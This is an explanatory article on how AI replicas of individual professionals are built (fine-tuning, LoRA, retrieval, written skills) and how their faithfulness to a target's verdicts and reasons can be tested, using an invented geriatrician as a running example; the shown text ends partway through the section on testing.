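# Faithfulness of AI replicas of living professionals

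## What is a replica of a living professional, and how is one built?

A replica of a living professional is an AI system meant to answer as one particular doctor, judge, scholar or colleague would. The person it imitates is called the target. Its makers build it from a corpus of the target's writings, recordings or messages. Most current replicas use a large language model, a program that can hold a conversation by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. They differ mainly in how their makers use the corpus to get the model to imitate the target. Researchers have made a replica of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, companies in China offer patients avatars of named doctors, and office workers have begun to make replicas of one another.

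### INTERNIST-1

People were trying to put one expert's judgment into a machine long before language models. In 1970 the physician Jack Myers stepped down after fifteen years as chairman of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh. He was known as the diagnostician to whom other good clinicians took their hardest cases. He and a computer scientist, Harry Pople, set out to write a program that could diagnose across all of internal medicine, a project some jokingly called "Jack in the box". Pople knew no medicine, so Myers took him through dozens of published cases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls having to explain at each small step what the clinical information meant and why he was considering certain diseases, an experience he compared to psychoanalysis.

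The nickname suits the first program better than its famous successor, INTERNIST-1. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (Miller, 2010) reports that the team gave up the first program, which was drawn from Myers's thinking aloud, after about a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case. Myers had a photographic memory, but he declined to use it as the source of knowledge for INTERNIST-1. A finding entered a disease's profile only if two separate groups had reliably reported it in the medical literature.

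In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the resulting program on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By then it contained over 500 disease profiles and had taken 15 person-years of work. It got 25 of the 43 major diagnoses right, compared with 28 for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the experts who had discussed the cases in print. A diagnosis counted as right if the pathologists had confirmed it or if everyone agreed on the clinical syndrome. The team did not compare the program's answers with the ones Myers would have given.

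### What makes a system a replica

INTERNIST-1 therefore began as something close to a replica and ended as a general expert system. An expert system should give correct answers, but a replica should give the answers its target would give, including the mistakes, and should give the target's view where competent doctors disagree.

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) gave an early definition along these lines, in which a mimetic model is an algorithm that learns from a specific person's data in some domain and simulates how that person would behave in new situations there. Its clearest example is chess. Ordinary engines play to win, but researchers have also trained engines to play like particular people, and such an engine has failed if it plays a brilliant move that the person would have missed. The paper also distinguishes the target, who is imitated, from the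 creator who builds the model, the operator who uses it and the interactor who deals with it. For a replica of a surgeon, these could be four different parties, or the surgeon could be the target, creator and operator at once.

Other authors use different names for much the same thing. *Social Media Clones* (2025) describes AI clones built on the data of a "Target". The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm prefer "digital duplicates", which they define as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people" (quoted in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, 2025). The word "partial" matters because nobody's corpus covers their whole working life.

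Personalised assistants are easy to confuse with replicas. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by purpose. A personalised agent is a tool customised for its user, whereas a personal agent replicates the user's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation. For example, a personalised assistant might learn that a lawyer likes short memos, but a replica would have to write the memo the lawyer would have written.

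The other is the imitation of a voice or face. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that a deepfake usually presents a fixed, precomputed piece of behaviour, whereas a mimetic model produces new behaviour in response to new situations. American law-makers use the word "replica" for the likeness alone. According to the summary in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), the NO FAKES Act defines a digital replica as an embodied sound, image or audiovisual recording of a person's likeness. A system could meet that definition while reading out a stranger's opinions in the target's voice. A text-only replica has no voice or face, so its faithfulness depends entirely on what it decides and why.

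### Fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this using a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. The base model is the general model before anyone has added material about the target. Fine-tuning means training the base model further on a smaller body of text, in this case the corpus.

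During training, a computer measures how badly the model predicts the text and shifts the weights so as to reduce that measure, the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a judge wrote "The motion is denied". If the model gives "denied" a probability of 0.9 after "The motion is", that token adds about 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The loss is the average of these amounts over the whole text. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log probabilities to maximise.

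The loss rewards only giving high probability to the words the target used. It has no separate term for the ruling, so a comma counts as much as the word "denied". The target's decisions still affect the loss through the tokens that express them. If the judge's opinions set out the facts before the outcome, a model that has learned how this judge gets from facts to outcomes will predict "denied" better, and its loss will fall. But learning the judge's favourite connectives can also lower the loss, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. It also does not measure anything about cases on which the judge never wrote.

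A personal corpus is small for this kind of training. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an unusually large one, ten years of a volunteer's private messages. After cleaning, it contained 12,151 conversations and about 1.16 million tokens, while base models are trained on trillions. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on this archive made its performance substantially worse, so they turned to a more restrained method.

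### LoRA

That method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, Hu and colleagues replace W with

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Multiplied together they give a table the same size as W. Training changes only B and A. B starts out as all zeros, so at the first step the product BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. It moves away from there as training goes on.

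In GPT-3, the large model that Hu and colleagues used as their example, one such matrix can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or 150,994,944 numbers. With a rank of 4, B has 12,288 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 12,288 columns. Together they hold 98,304 numbers, 1,536 times fewer. The reduction for the whole model is larger because Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices. The file they had to save for each new version of GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. By their arithmetic, a hundred adapted versions take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A firm could keep a single base model and swap in a small file for each doctor or lawyer.

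The low rank limits what the correction can change. At rank 4, it can combine only four independent patterns, however large the matrix. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model needs no more than a few such patterns, and on their language tasks LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning. Later results are more mixed. According to the summary in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), LoRA often falls short of full fine-tuning but also makes the model forget less of what it knew. The reduced forgetting fits what Guo and colleagues saw when they used rank 4, as in the example above, on a model with 7 billion weights.

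The shortfall may matter more for professional judgment than for chat. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on multi-step procedures, and full fine-tuning scored higher on every criterion. The gap was widest for insurance, the most complex procedure tested. Raising LoRA's rank did not help. On a travel-booking task, the task-success score, graded by GPT-4.1, fell from 3.69 at rank 16 to 3.10 at rank 128. A professional's habits can also be procedures, such as a physician ruling out three diagnoses before considering a fourth. But the paper tested standard procedures, not one person's way of working, so the result applies to replicas only by analogy.

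The personal part can be even smaller than a LoRA file. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) freeze the language model and learn just 128 numbers for each person from that person's posts. A shared adapter turns these into 24 vectors placed before the question, where they work much like a written instruction. Training again uses next-token prediction, with an added penalty unless a person's own numbers predict their posts better than someone else's do. Cho and Cheong then put interview questions to the conditioned model and had a classifier guess the person's personality type from the answers. The classifier scored 0.782 on MBTI types, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.588 on a second set of people, who had questionnaire scores for other traits. Matching someone's personality is also different from matching their judgment, since two introverted cardiologists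 may treat the same patient differently.

### Retrieval and memory

Retrieval changes the model's input without changing the model itself. The builder splits the corpus into passages, and a separate program converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When someone asks the replica a question, the same program converts the question, and the system adds the passages with the closest lists to the model's input along with the question. Guo and colleagues retrieved up to five passages per answer, required a similarity of at least 0.35 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and removed near-duplicates.

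Memory systems prepare the raw material before searching it. In A-Mem, which Guo and colleagues also tried, a language model turns the material into notes with keywords and links between them, and the search runs over those notes. Builders can combine any of these methods with fine-tuning, and Guo and colleagues also tested such hybrids.

Retrieval is attractive because it puts the target's own words in front of the model when it answers. A new article by the target takes effect as soon as someone adds it to the store, with no retraining, and users can check which passages the system fetched. The weakness is that a search for passages similar to the question favours those on the same subject, while the passage that reveals how a surgeon would decide about a heart valve may be an old email about a hernia in a frail patient. In an out-of-corpus case, one that nothing in the corpus settles,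 retrieval can at best supply related passages and leave the base model to extrapolate.

### Written instructions

The easiest method is to put a written description of the person before every question. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) includes the instructions for one such "digital twin", which had to predict how a study participant would rate a new message. The instructions contain the participant's details and up to seven messages the participant had already rated, and they tell the model to stay faithful to those ratings. Other builders supply far more material. Wellyanto and colleagues mention a team that put two hours of interview transcript into the input. Their own system combines instructions with retrieval from ten years of one author's messages.

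COLLEAGUE.SKILL, an open-source system from China, automates the writing of the description. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that the engineer Zhou Tianyi made it in under four hours, with departing co-workers and their unmaintained documents in mind. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works.

The user names a target and supplies traces of that person's work: chat logs from Slack or WeChat, emails, design documents, screenshots and comments on other people's code. Software converts these to a common format and stores them locally. A language model then extracts material for two tracks. The capability track contains the target's working methods, technical standards, review criteria and rules of thumb for decisions. The behaviour track describes how the target communicates and deals with people. For an engineer who reviewed her team's software, the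 capability track might include the rule that authentication, input validation and the exposure of sensitive data come before lesser problems, and the behaviour track might record how she words a refusal. Zhou and colleagues separate the two because they think many failures of persona systems come from mixing up knowledge, judgment and tone. A user can use the capability track alone, without the imitation of the target's manner.

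Another program packs both tracks into a "skill", a folder of plain-text instructions that AI agents such as Claude Code or Codex can load. The agent first loads only the skill's name and a short description, then loads the rest when someone invokes the skill. No step changes the model's weights, so the same folder may produce noticeably different replicas on agents that run different base models.

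Zhou and colleagues expect the first version to be imperfect, and users correct it in ordinary language. If the complaint is about the work, the system writes a patch that replaces the section of the capability file with the same heading, or adds a new section if none matches. If a user objects that "he would not say that", the system stores a record with three fields: the scene, the wrong behaviour and the correct one. In either case, it archives the old version, raises the version number and regenerates the package. Users can roll back to an earlier version.

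Anyone can open the capability file and object to a rule, which makes the replica easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model. But corrections may come from someone other than the target, and they record what that person believes about the target. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can encode an editor's bias and make disputed traces look settled.

They leave open whether the finished skill decides as the colleague would. They do not claim their skills "faithfully reproduce a person", and they report no comparison with the judgments of any person a skill was modeled on. They name one relevant test, which is whether a colleague skill catches the same problems in review as the expert it came from. The project's public gallery listed 215 skills in May 2026, which they offer as a sign of distribution, not quality.

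### What a corpus leaves out

Each of these methods starts from what the target has put on record, which is an unrepresentative selection of a professional's work and includes very little about routine decisions. *An ethnographic exploration of influences on prescribing in general practice* found that family doctors rarely looked medicines up. They relied on "mindlines", personal mental lists built up from experience and talk with colleagues, and one doctor described always prescribing the drugs he or she knew offhand. In *The decision-making processes of UK general practice nurse prescribers*, nurses thought aloud over written cases, and most of them simply recalled the right drug. One went straight from shingles to aciclovir, with the dose and the number of days. The nurses then checked for allergies and interactions, though most relied on the computer to warn them of interactions. A patient's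 record will show the drug, but it is unlikely to show that the choice was automatic or that software did part of the checking. The professional's articles and lectures will probably omit such cases altogether, because people publish on unusual ones.

Published work also often leaves out its author's doubts, so a replica built from it would tend to be more certain than its target is. A judge who nearly decided the other way usually publishes an opinion that argues for the result, and a scholar who has half abandoned a theory may tell a friend years before saying so in print. Private messages, such as those COLLEAGUE.SKILL takes in, may record some of these doubts.

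Experts also rely on factors they never write down because they are not aware of them. Myers came across this in 1971. He called much of a diagnostician's anatomical knowledge "subconscious" because the doctor knows where the liver is but seldom has to think about it. When he had to explain his reasoning to Pople, he included such details, which made his account misleading about how he usually worked, though it was medically accurate. Pople programmed the details, and Myers blamed them for making the program slow and causing it to run in circles.

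Psychologists get at hidden factors by experiment instead. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the protocol for a study of treatment decisions, describes a technique called lens modelling. The researcher writes a series of short cases, varies several facts from one case to the next, and fits the doctor's judgments with an equation of the form

judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

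in which each x is a fact about the patient and each b is the weight that the doctor in effect gives it. The equation can predict the doctor's judgments well without describing what went through the doctor's mind. The researchers expected to find some doctors giving weight to facts with no bearing on the outcome of treatment, and a doctor is unlikely to have confessed to that in an article. The technique needs fresh answers from the target, though, and no amount of old text can stand in for them.

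Gaps are harder to notice in a replica that runs on a language model than they were in INTERNIST-1. When a patient had a finding that was missing from a disease's profile, INTERNIST-1 counted the finding against that disease. Myers found such omissions troublesome, but repeated use exposed many of them. In a replica, the base model can produce a plausible answer to almost any professional question from what millions of other people have written. When the corpus doesn't cover a question, the user gets that general answer in the target's vocabulary.

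## What would it mean for a replica to be faithful?

A replica can match a professional's wording, their stated positions, the verdicts they would reach on particular cases, and their reasons for those verdicts. It can match any one of these without matching the others. Faithfulness depends mainly on verdicts and reasons, because wording is style and the professional still has to decide how a stated position applies to a particular patient or dispute.

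### Wording, positions, verdicts and reasons

Ruth Hallam, an invented geriatrician, has argued in several articles that doctors are too quick to withhold blood thinners from old people who fall. She sees a man of 84 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. He has fallen twice this winter, and half of last month's tablets are still in his pill box. Hallam would hold off on prescribing a blood thinner until a nurse can supervise his tablets, because a man who takes one irregularly risks bleeding without getting much protection against stroke. She has never written about patients who forget their tablets. She would begin her answer, as she usually does, with "First things first".

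Each of the four replicas below gets one thing right.

| What matches | The replica's answer | Where it departs from Hallam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | First things first. Falls rule out a blood thinner at his age, so give him aspirin. | Her articles argue the opposite about falls, and she would not prescribe aspirin. |
| Stated position | Falls are seldom a reason to withhold a blood thinner. Start it today. | She would wait, because of the pill box. |
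| Verdict | Hold off for now, because he may fall and bleed. | She has rejected this reason in print. |
| Reasons | What matters is whether he takes his tablets. His daughter can phone him every morning, so start today, although Hallam's articles advise against it after a fall. | She would not rely on phone calls, and her articles say no such thing. |

The replica that matches only Hallam's verdict is the hardest to detect, because comparing verdicts on this patient would show no difference. If the next patient falls just as often but takes every tablet, Hallam will prescribe and the replica will refuse. Reasons matter to faithfulness because they determine the verdicts in untested cases.

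*TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for digital twins, draws similar distinctions. It divides the imitation of a person into six capabilities, including memory, reasoning and lexical fidelity. It also criticises earlier benchmarks for often measuring only how accurately a model predicts behaviour.

A person's reasons are harder to establish, because experts describe their own thinking imperfectly. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o replied to students' mistakes. In one condition it was given guidance drawn from real tutoring conversations, and in another it was given a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors. The paper concludes that examples of what experts did were critical, and that imposing a structure modelled on their own account was counterproductive. The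 scores measured how useful, caring and human the replies were, not whether they matched any particular tutor. Still, the results suggest that a replica could repeat an expert's explanation of her method without following that method.

A more practical definition is that a fact is one of Hallam's reasons if changing only that fact would change her verdict or make her less sure of it. A tester can then describe the same patient to Hallam and the replica, now with an empty pill box, and see whether both answers change.

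### Which Hallam?

A replica can't match what a professional would say today, what she would say without slips and what she would say after reflection when they differ. Suppose Hallam sees the man at the end of a long clinic, overlooks the pill box and prescribes the drug. That is what she would say today. Without the slip, she would have waited. If she then spent a month reading about telephone reminders, she might decide that the daughter's calls would do after all.

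The first two differ when the professional slips. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, wrote that a clinician "has his days", and that boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction lead him to judge the same case differently on different occasions. He also quoted the psychologists Naylor and Schenck, who defined a judge's policy as the best prediction of what the judge will do, as opposed to what the judge actually does. By that definition, Hallam's policy is to wait, even on the afternoon when she prescribes.

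A slip is different from a mistaken belief. If Hallam always overestimates the risk of bleeding in small women, she is wrong about medicine, but she is following her own policy. A replica that left out her slips should still make this mistake. Reflection might correct it, but might also change views that were right. The views she would reach depend on what she reads, whom she talks to and how long she reflects. Only Hallam can do this reflection, so her old texts cannot confirm a builder's claim that a replica gives her considered view of a new question.

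The corpus usually mixes these versions of a person. A professional writes articles at a desk, over several drafts, but may write messages at the end of a clinic. Professionals also change their minds over a long career, and a replica that blends Hallam's views from 2006 with her present ones may express a view she never held.

The right standard depends on the use. A lawyer who wants to know how a judge will rule on Monday needs a prediction that includes the effect of any bad mood that day. A hospital that consults a replica while Hallam is on leave needs her judgment without the effects of tiredness. For most professional purposes, the most workable standard is probably what the target would usually say, as of a stated date. This standard keeps the target's settled convictions, right or wrong. Testers can estimate the usual answer by giving the target the same case more than once, which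 also yields the target's retest rate.

### Judgmental bootstrapping

Long before language models, psychologists built versions of experts that didn't make slips, using a method they called judgmental bootstrapping. The researcher fits a formula to an expert's judgments, as in lens modelling, and then uses it in place of the expert. The formula often predicts the outcomes of cases better than the expert does, even though the researcher doesn't use the outcomes to fit it.

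Goldberg's data came from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to that psychologist's ratings. He then compared the ratings and the formulas' results with the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was fitted to in 86% of cases. The average correlation with the diagnosis was .31 for the formulas and .28 for the psychologists, so the gain was consistent but small. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

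The lens model equation, which Goldberg took from earlier work on judgment, shows where the gain comes from:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

Its terms are all correlations:

- rₐ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the true outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcomes, or how well the best weighted sum of the facts tracks them.
- Rₛ is the predictability of the expert, or how well a weighted sum of the same facts tracks the expert's judgments.
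- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high when the expert weighs the facts much as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert picks up something real that the sums miss, such as a telling combination of symptoms.

For Goldberg's average psychologist, G was .68, Rₑ .46, Rₛ .77 and C .08. The first product is about .24 and the second about .05, which add up to the observed .28, apart from rounding.

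Now put the formula in the expert's place. A weighted sum predicts itself perfectly, so Rₛ becomes 1, the second product vanishes, and the formula's accuracy is simply G Rₑ, or .31. The advantage of formula over expert is therefore

Δ = G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) − C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The formula leaves out the expert's inconsistency, which improves its accuracy, but it also leaves out any valid insight that did not fit a weighted sum. In Goldberg's data, the gain was slightly larger than the loss.

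In this setting Rₛ also measures how closely the formula follows its expert. As Rₛ approaches 1, Δ shrinks to zero, because the formula can outdo the expert only where the two differ. Since the formula's accuracy, G Rₑ, does not contain Rₛ, a formula that hardly follows its expert could be as accurate as one that follows its expert closely.

### Random weights

Goldberg's explanation was that the formula captures the expert's policy and leaves out the noise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by checking whether the expert's own weights mattered. He and Bernard Corrigan had generated 10,000 formulas for each of several data sets with weights chosen at random, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against. On Goldberg's patients, the random formulas had an average correlation of .30 with the diagnosis, against .31 for the models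 of the psychologists. A formula that weighted every score equally reached .34. In predicting how professors would later rate graduate students, the correlation was .19 for the admissions committee, .25 for the model of the committee, .39 for the random formulas and .48 for equal weights.

This suggests that a replica's accuracy is not good evidence that it has captured its target. The random formulas contained nothing of any particular psychologist, yet they were about as accurate as the formulas based on individual psychologists.

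Dawes also explains why agreement on ordinary cases tells us little about how someone weighs the facts. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80. A doctor who counts frailty double and one who counts stroke risk double will therefore agree on most patients, so a tester has to pick patients for whom the two considerations conflict to tell the doctors apart. A replica that agreed with Hallam on a hundred routine patients might be merely "paramorphic", Dawes's term for a model that matches only the verdicts.

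The expert still had to choose the facts. Dawes thought that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the features they had recorded did. In Hallam's case, much of the skill lay in looking in the pill box. If a replica receives a typed summary without the pill box, we can't tell whether it shares that skill.

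Later work supports bootstrapping but makes the gain look modest for experts. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than their models did (74% right against 72%). When Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and reanalysed the data, most of the models beat the officers. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The model beat the human on 42 of them, with an average gain of .07 in correlation. The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, but the confidence interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, so their gain may be zero. Correcting for measurement error raised the overall estimate to .23 on the tasks with enough data. Even a small gain is enough to show that a copy can outperform the person it copies.

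### More accurate than the target

Language models can improve on the people they imitate in a similar way. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved this for an expert whose only errors are random. Suppose Hallam knows which of four treatments is right, but picks at random a fifth of the time. Overall, she chooses the right one 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A model that learned these probabilities exactly and sampled from them would also be right 85% of the time. But builders can lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable answer. Near zero, the model always gives that answer, so in this example it would always be right.

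In this example, removing the slips also improves the match with Hallam's individual verdicts. The model that never slips would agree with her 85% of the time, compared with 73% for a model that slipped as often as she does but independently, because the two would usually slip on different patients. Low temperature doesn't correct habitual mistakes, though. If Hallam chose a wrong treatment 60% of the time, the model would choose it every time.

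Zhang and colleagues' own experiments used games by many chess players, not one. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1,000 and another on games by players rated up to 1,300. At low temperature, both models played at about 1,500. Different players' errors partly cancelled out, as in a vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two ways a model can outperform the people it learned from: it can draw on whichever person knows the subject, or combine facts that no single person knew together. In the paper's experiment on cancelling errors, simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, each knowing only a fifth of the facts. A model trained on the writing of 100 of them answered over 80% of the questions correctly.

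A replica inherits all this from its base model. If Hallam knows little about a rare kidney disease, her replica may be unfaithful by giving the right answer in her voice. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) calls the general problem "hyper-accuracy distortion". It put ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has, to simulated members of the public. With the most advanced model tested, most of the simulated people got all ten exactly right. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists "hyper-rationality" among five ways digital twins distort the real people they are based on.

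A replica can also drift towards the typical member of a group. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two language models the profiles of 14,000 participants in a European survey and asked for each person's opinions. The models' answers correlated at .59 and .55 with the answer expected of someone with that profile, but at only .28 and .26 with the person's actual answer. Real people's answers correlated at .44 with the expected one, so the models' answers were more typical than the people's. Suchecki and Florès compare this to the simple formulas in Dawes. A replica of Hallam that did the same would answer like a sensible average geriatrician, and a panel of geriatricians might rate its answers above hers.

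A high score on a medical or bar exam therefore cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Cases where the professional is wrong, or where competent colleagues disagree, best distinguish a replica of that person from a good general adviser.

### Distance from the corpus

How much a match proves also depends on how far the question lies from anything the target has written. For Hallam, the distance might increase as follows:

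1. A paraphrase of a published question. A colleague asks whether falls are a good reason to withhold a blood thinner. Retrieving the right article is enough, so a correct answer shows only that the replica can report a stated position.
2. A new case of a familiar kind. Another patient has fallen, with a different mix of illnesses. The replica has to apply her known views and balance them as she would.
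3. A new kind of question. A hospital asks whether dying patients should stop taking blood thinners, which she has never discussed. The replica has to carry her reasons over to a different problem, and Hallam herself may not have a settled answer.
4. A question on which events since the last text matter. A new drug has come out, or a large trial has changed her mind. Her reasons may be the same, but the corpus lacks the facts to which she would now apply them.

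Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) gives some idea of how quickly accuracy falls across the middle of this scale. They trained a model on the answers of 68,846 Americans to 3,699 survey questions from 1972 to 2021, then tested it on answers they had withheld. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", where .5 is guessing. The score was .868 when other people's answers to the same question were in the training data, and .701 when nobody's were. Their language model was small by current standards, and survey opinions are simpler than clinical judgments, so the direction of the result is more informative than the exact numbers.

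The results on time are less encouraging for replicas than they look. The model still scored .852 when predicting answers to a question from a later year than any in which its data included that question. But it had been given the same people's answers to other questions from that year, and a replica whose corpus stopped two years ago has no such recent information about its target.

Missing information may not make a replica sound less certain. Suchecki and Florès removed from each profile the three facts that most influenced one model's answers to a question. On average, the share of the model's answers that matched the most common one then rose from 45% to 55%. This suggests that replicas will also give more conventional answers as questions move further from what their corpus covers.

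A replica's answers can also become outdated, even on questions close to those in its corpus. If a trial published last month had persuaded Hallam that falls matter more than she thought, the replica would still give her old answer to a paraphrase of the question in her best-known article.

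## How can judgments outside the corpus be tested?

A prediction test gives the same new cases to the target and the replica separately and counts how often they reach the same verdict. That count is hard to interpret by itself. If a replica of Ruth Hallam, the invented geriatrician, matches her on 70 cases out of 100, it may have captured something of her judgment, or it may be giving the answer that most geriatricians would give. The tester also needs to know how often Hallam's colleagues agree with her and how often she gives the same verdict when she sees a case again. Many of the methods for measuring this come from survey research and from studies of how consistently clinicians rate the same material.

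### Writing the cases

The tester first writes cases that call for the target's professional judgment but that the corpus doesn't settle. One for Hallam might describe a woman of 88 who takes a blood thinner twice a day and is moving to a care home where staff can give tablets only in the morning. The question would be whether her doctor should switch her to a once-daily drug or ask the home to make an exception. Two fixed options make the results easiest to analyse. The description has to include the facts Hallam would ask about, or she and the replica may make different assumptions about the patient.

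Next, for each case, someone who knows the corpus well looks for a passage that settles it. If they find one, the tester moves the case to a separate set.

The test should include some cases on which competent colleagues would disagree, since routine cases rarely show how someone weighs the facts. It also needs routine cases, reported separately, to show how the replica does on ordinary patients. It helps to write some cases in pairs that differ by one fact, such as whether the patient once had a bleeding stomach ulcer. Nobody should try the cases on the replica at this stage, since the tester might be tempted to keep the ones it answers well.

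### Leaks and time splits

A leak occurs when the replica can draw on the target's answer to a test case, or to a very similar one, so it doesn't have to extrapolate. The answer may be in the corpus or in the base model's training data.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans and built simulations from the interviews to predict each person's survey answers. To check whether the interviews had already covered the survey questions, they screened all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question, first with a language model and then by hand. They dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions because the interviewer had asked almost the same thing.

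Answers to related questions can also help a simulation predict the withheld one. In an earlier analysis of 100 of these people, simulations built from their survey answers were 64% accurate when the researchers withheld only the question being predicted, and 60% accurate when they withheld the whole block of questions around it. A similar test for Hallam would remove everything she has written about care homes before testing the replica on that subject. The tested version would then draw on a little less material than the one in use, so its score might be slightly too low.

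Leaks into the base model are harder to rule out, because few testers can search its training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of such a leak when they tested digital twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment but none in a new one, probably because the base model's training data included accounts of the classic one. A judge's replica has the same problem on a larger scale. Leaving last year's rulings out of the corpus doesn't help if the base model was trained on them and on the press coverage.

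A time split tests the replica only on decisions that the target made after a cutoff date, which must be later than both the last text in the corpus and the end of the base model's training data. The strictest version uses answers that do not exist yet. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions on 8 July 2026, before a survey of Baltimore residents had begun, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Ten of the questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, however, so they repeated the analysis on the other 12. The correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of the questions, by average answer, was .80 on those 12 and .71 on all 22. Memory of the older survey therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, though predicting a city's averages is a different task from predicting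 one person's answers.

With a time split, a mismatch may mean only that Hallam has changed her mind since the cutoff. Cases written for the test avoid this problem if the corpus is recent. They also protect against leaks, as long as her answers stay off any system that the builder or the replica can read.

### The target's answers

The target answers privately, before anyone runs the replica on the cases. If Hallam saw the replica's answer first, a plausible argument might persuade her to agree with a judgment she wouldn't have reached herself. For each case she gives a verdict, how sure she is, and the facts that decided it. She can also mark a case as unclear, and the tester can drop it without knowing how the replica would have done.

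The builder shouldn't see these answers until the replica has given its own. The builder also has to freeze the replica before the run, including its corpus, instructions and base model version. This matters especially for systems such as COLLEAGUE.SKILL, which users keep correcting. Bafna and colleagues had the model answer first instead, which works equally well if the model's answers stay sealed.

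Some weeks later, the target answers some of the cases again without seeing her earlier answers. The gap should be long enough for her to forget them but short enough that her views have probably not changed. *The Queensland high risk foot form (QHRFF)*, a study of a form for recording foot disease, allowed one to four weeks, on the grounds that a clinician needed at least a week of full clinical work to forget. The rheumatologists in *Development and psychometric evaluation of a physician global assessment* waited three months, then rescored patients from their own notes with the original score and the patient's name hidden. A tester can disguise the cases further by changing names and incidental details.

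Repeating a case both on the same day and on later days helps separate slips from changes of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices twice within each session and again across five sessions. Someone who contradicts herself within an hour is probably inconsistent. If she is steady within each session but gives a different answer a month later, she has more likely changed her view.

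The tester has to measure the retest rate for each target, because people vary greatly in how consistently they repeat their own judgments. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, three expert raters judged the same material twice, two weeks apart. Their consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.93, 0.65 and 0.60.

### Peers and the base model

Colleagues with similar training then answer the same cases, without seeing one another's answers or the target's. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) used the same precaution when it asked experts to apply a set of standards, before testing an automated judge against them. The peer baseline is the share of cases on which a colleague agrees with the target. It shows how well a user could predict Hallam's answers by asking another competent geriatrician what she thinks and assuming that Hallam would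 say the same. Several peers are better than one, since a single colleague may be unusually like or unlike Hallam.

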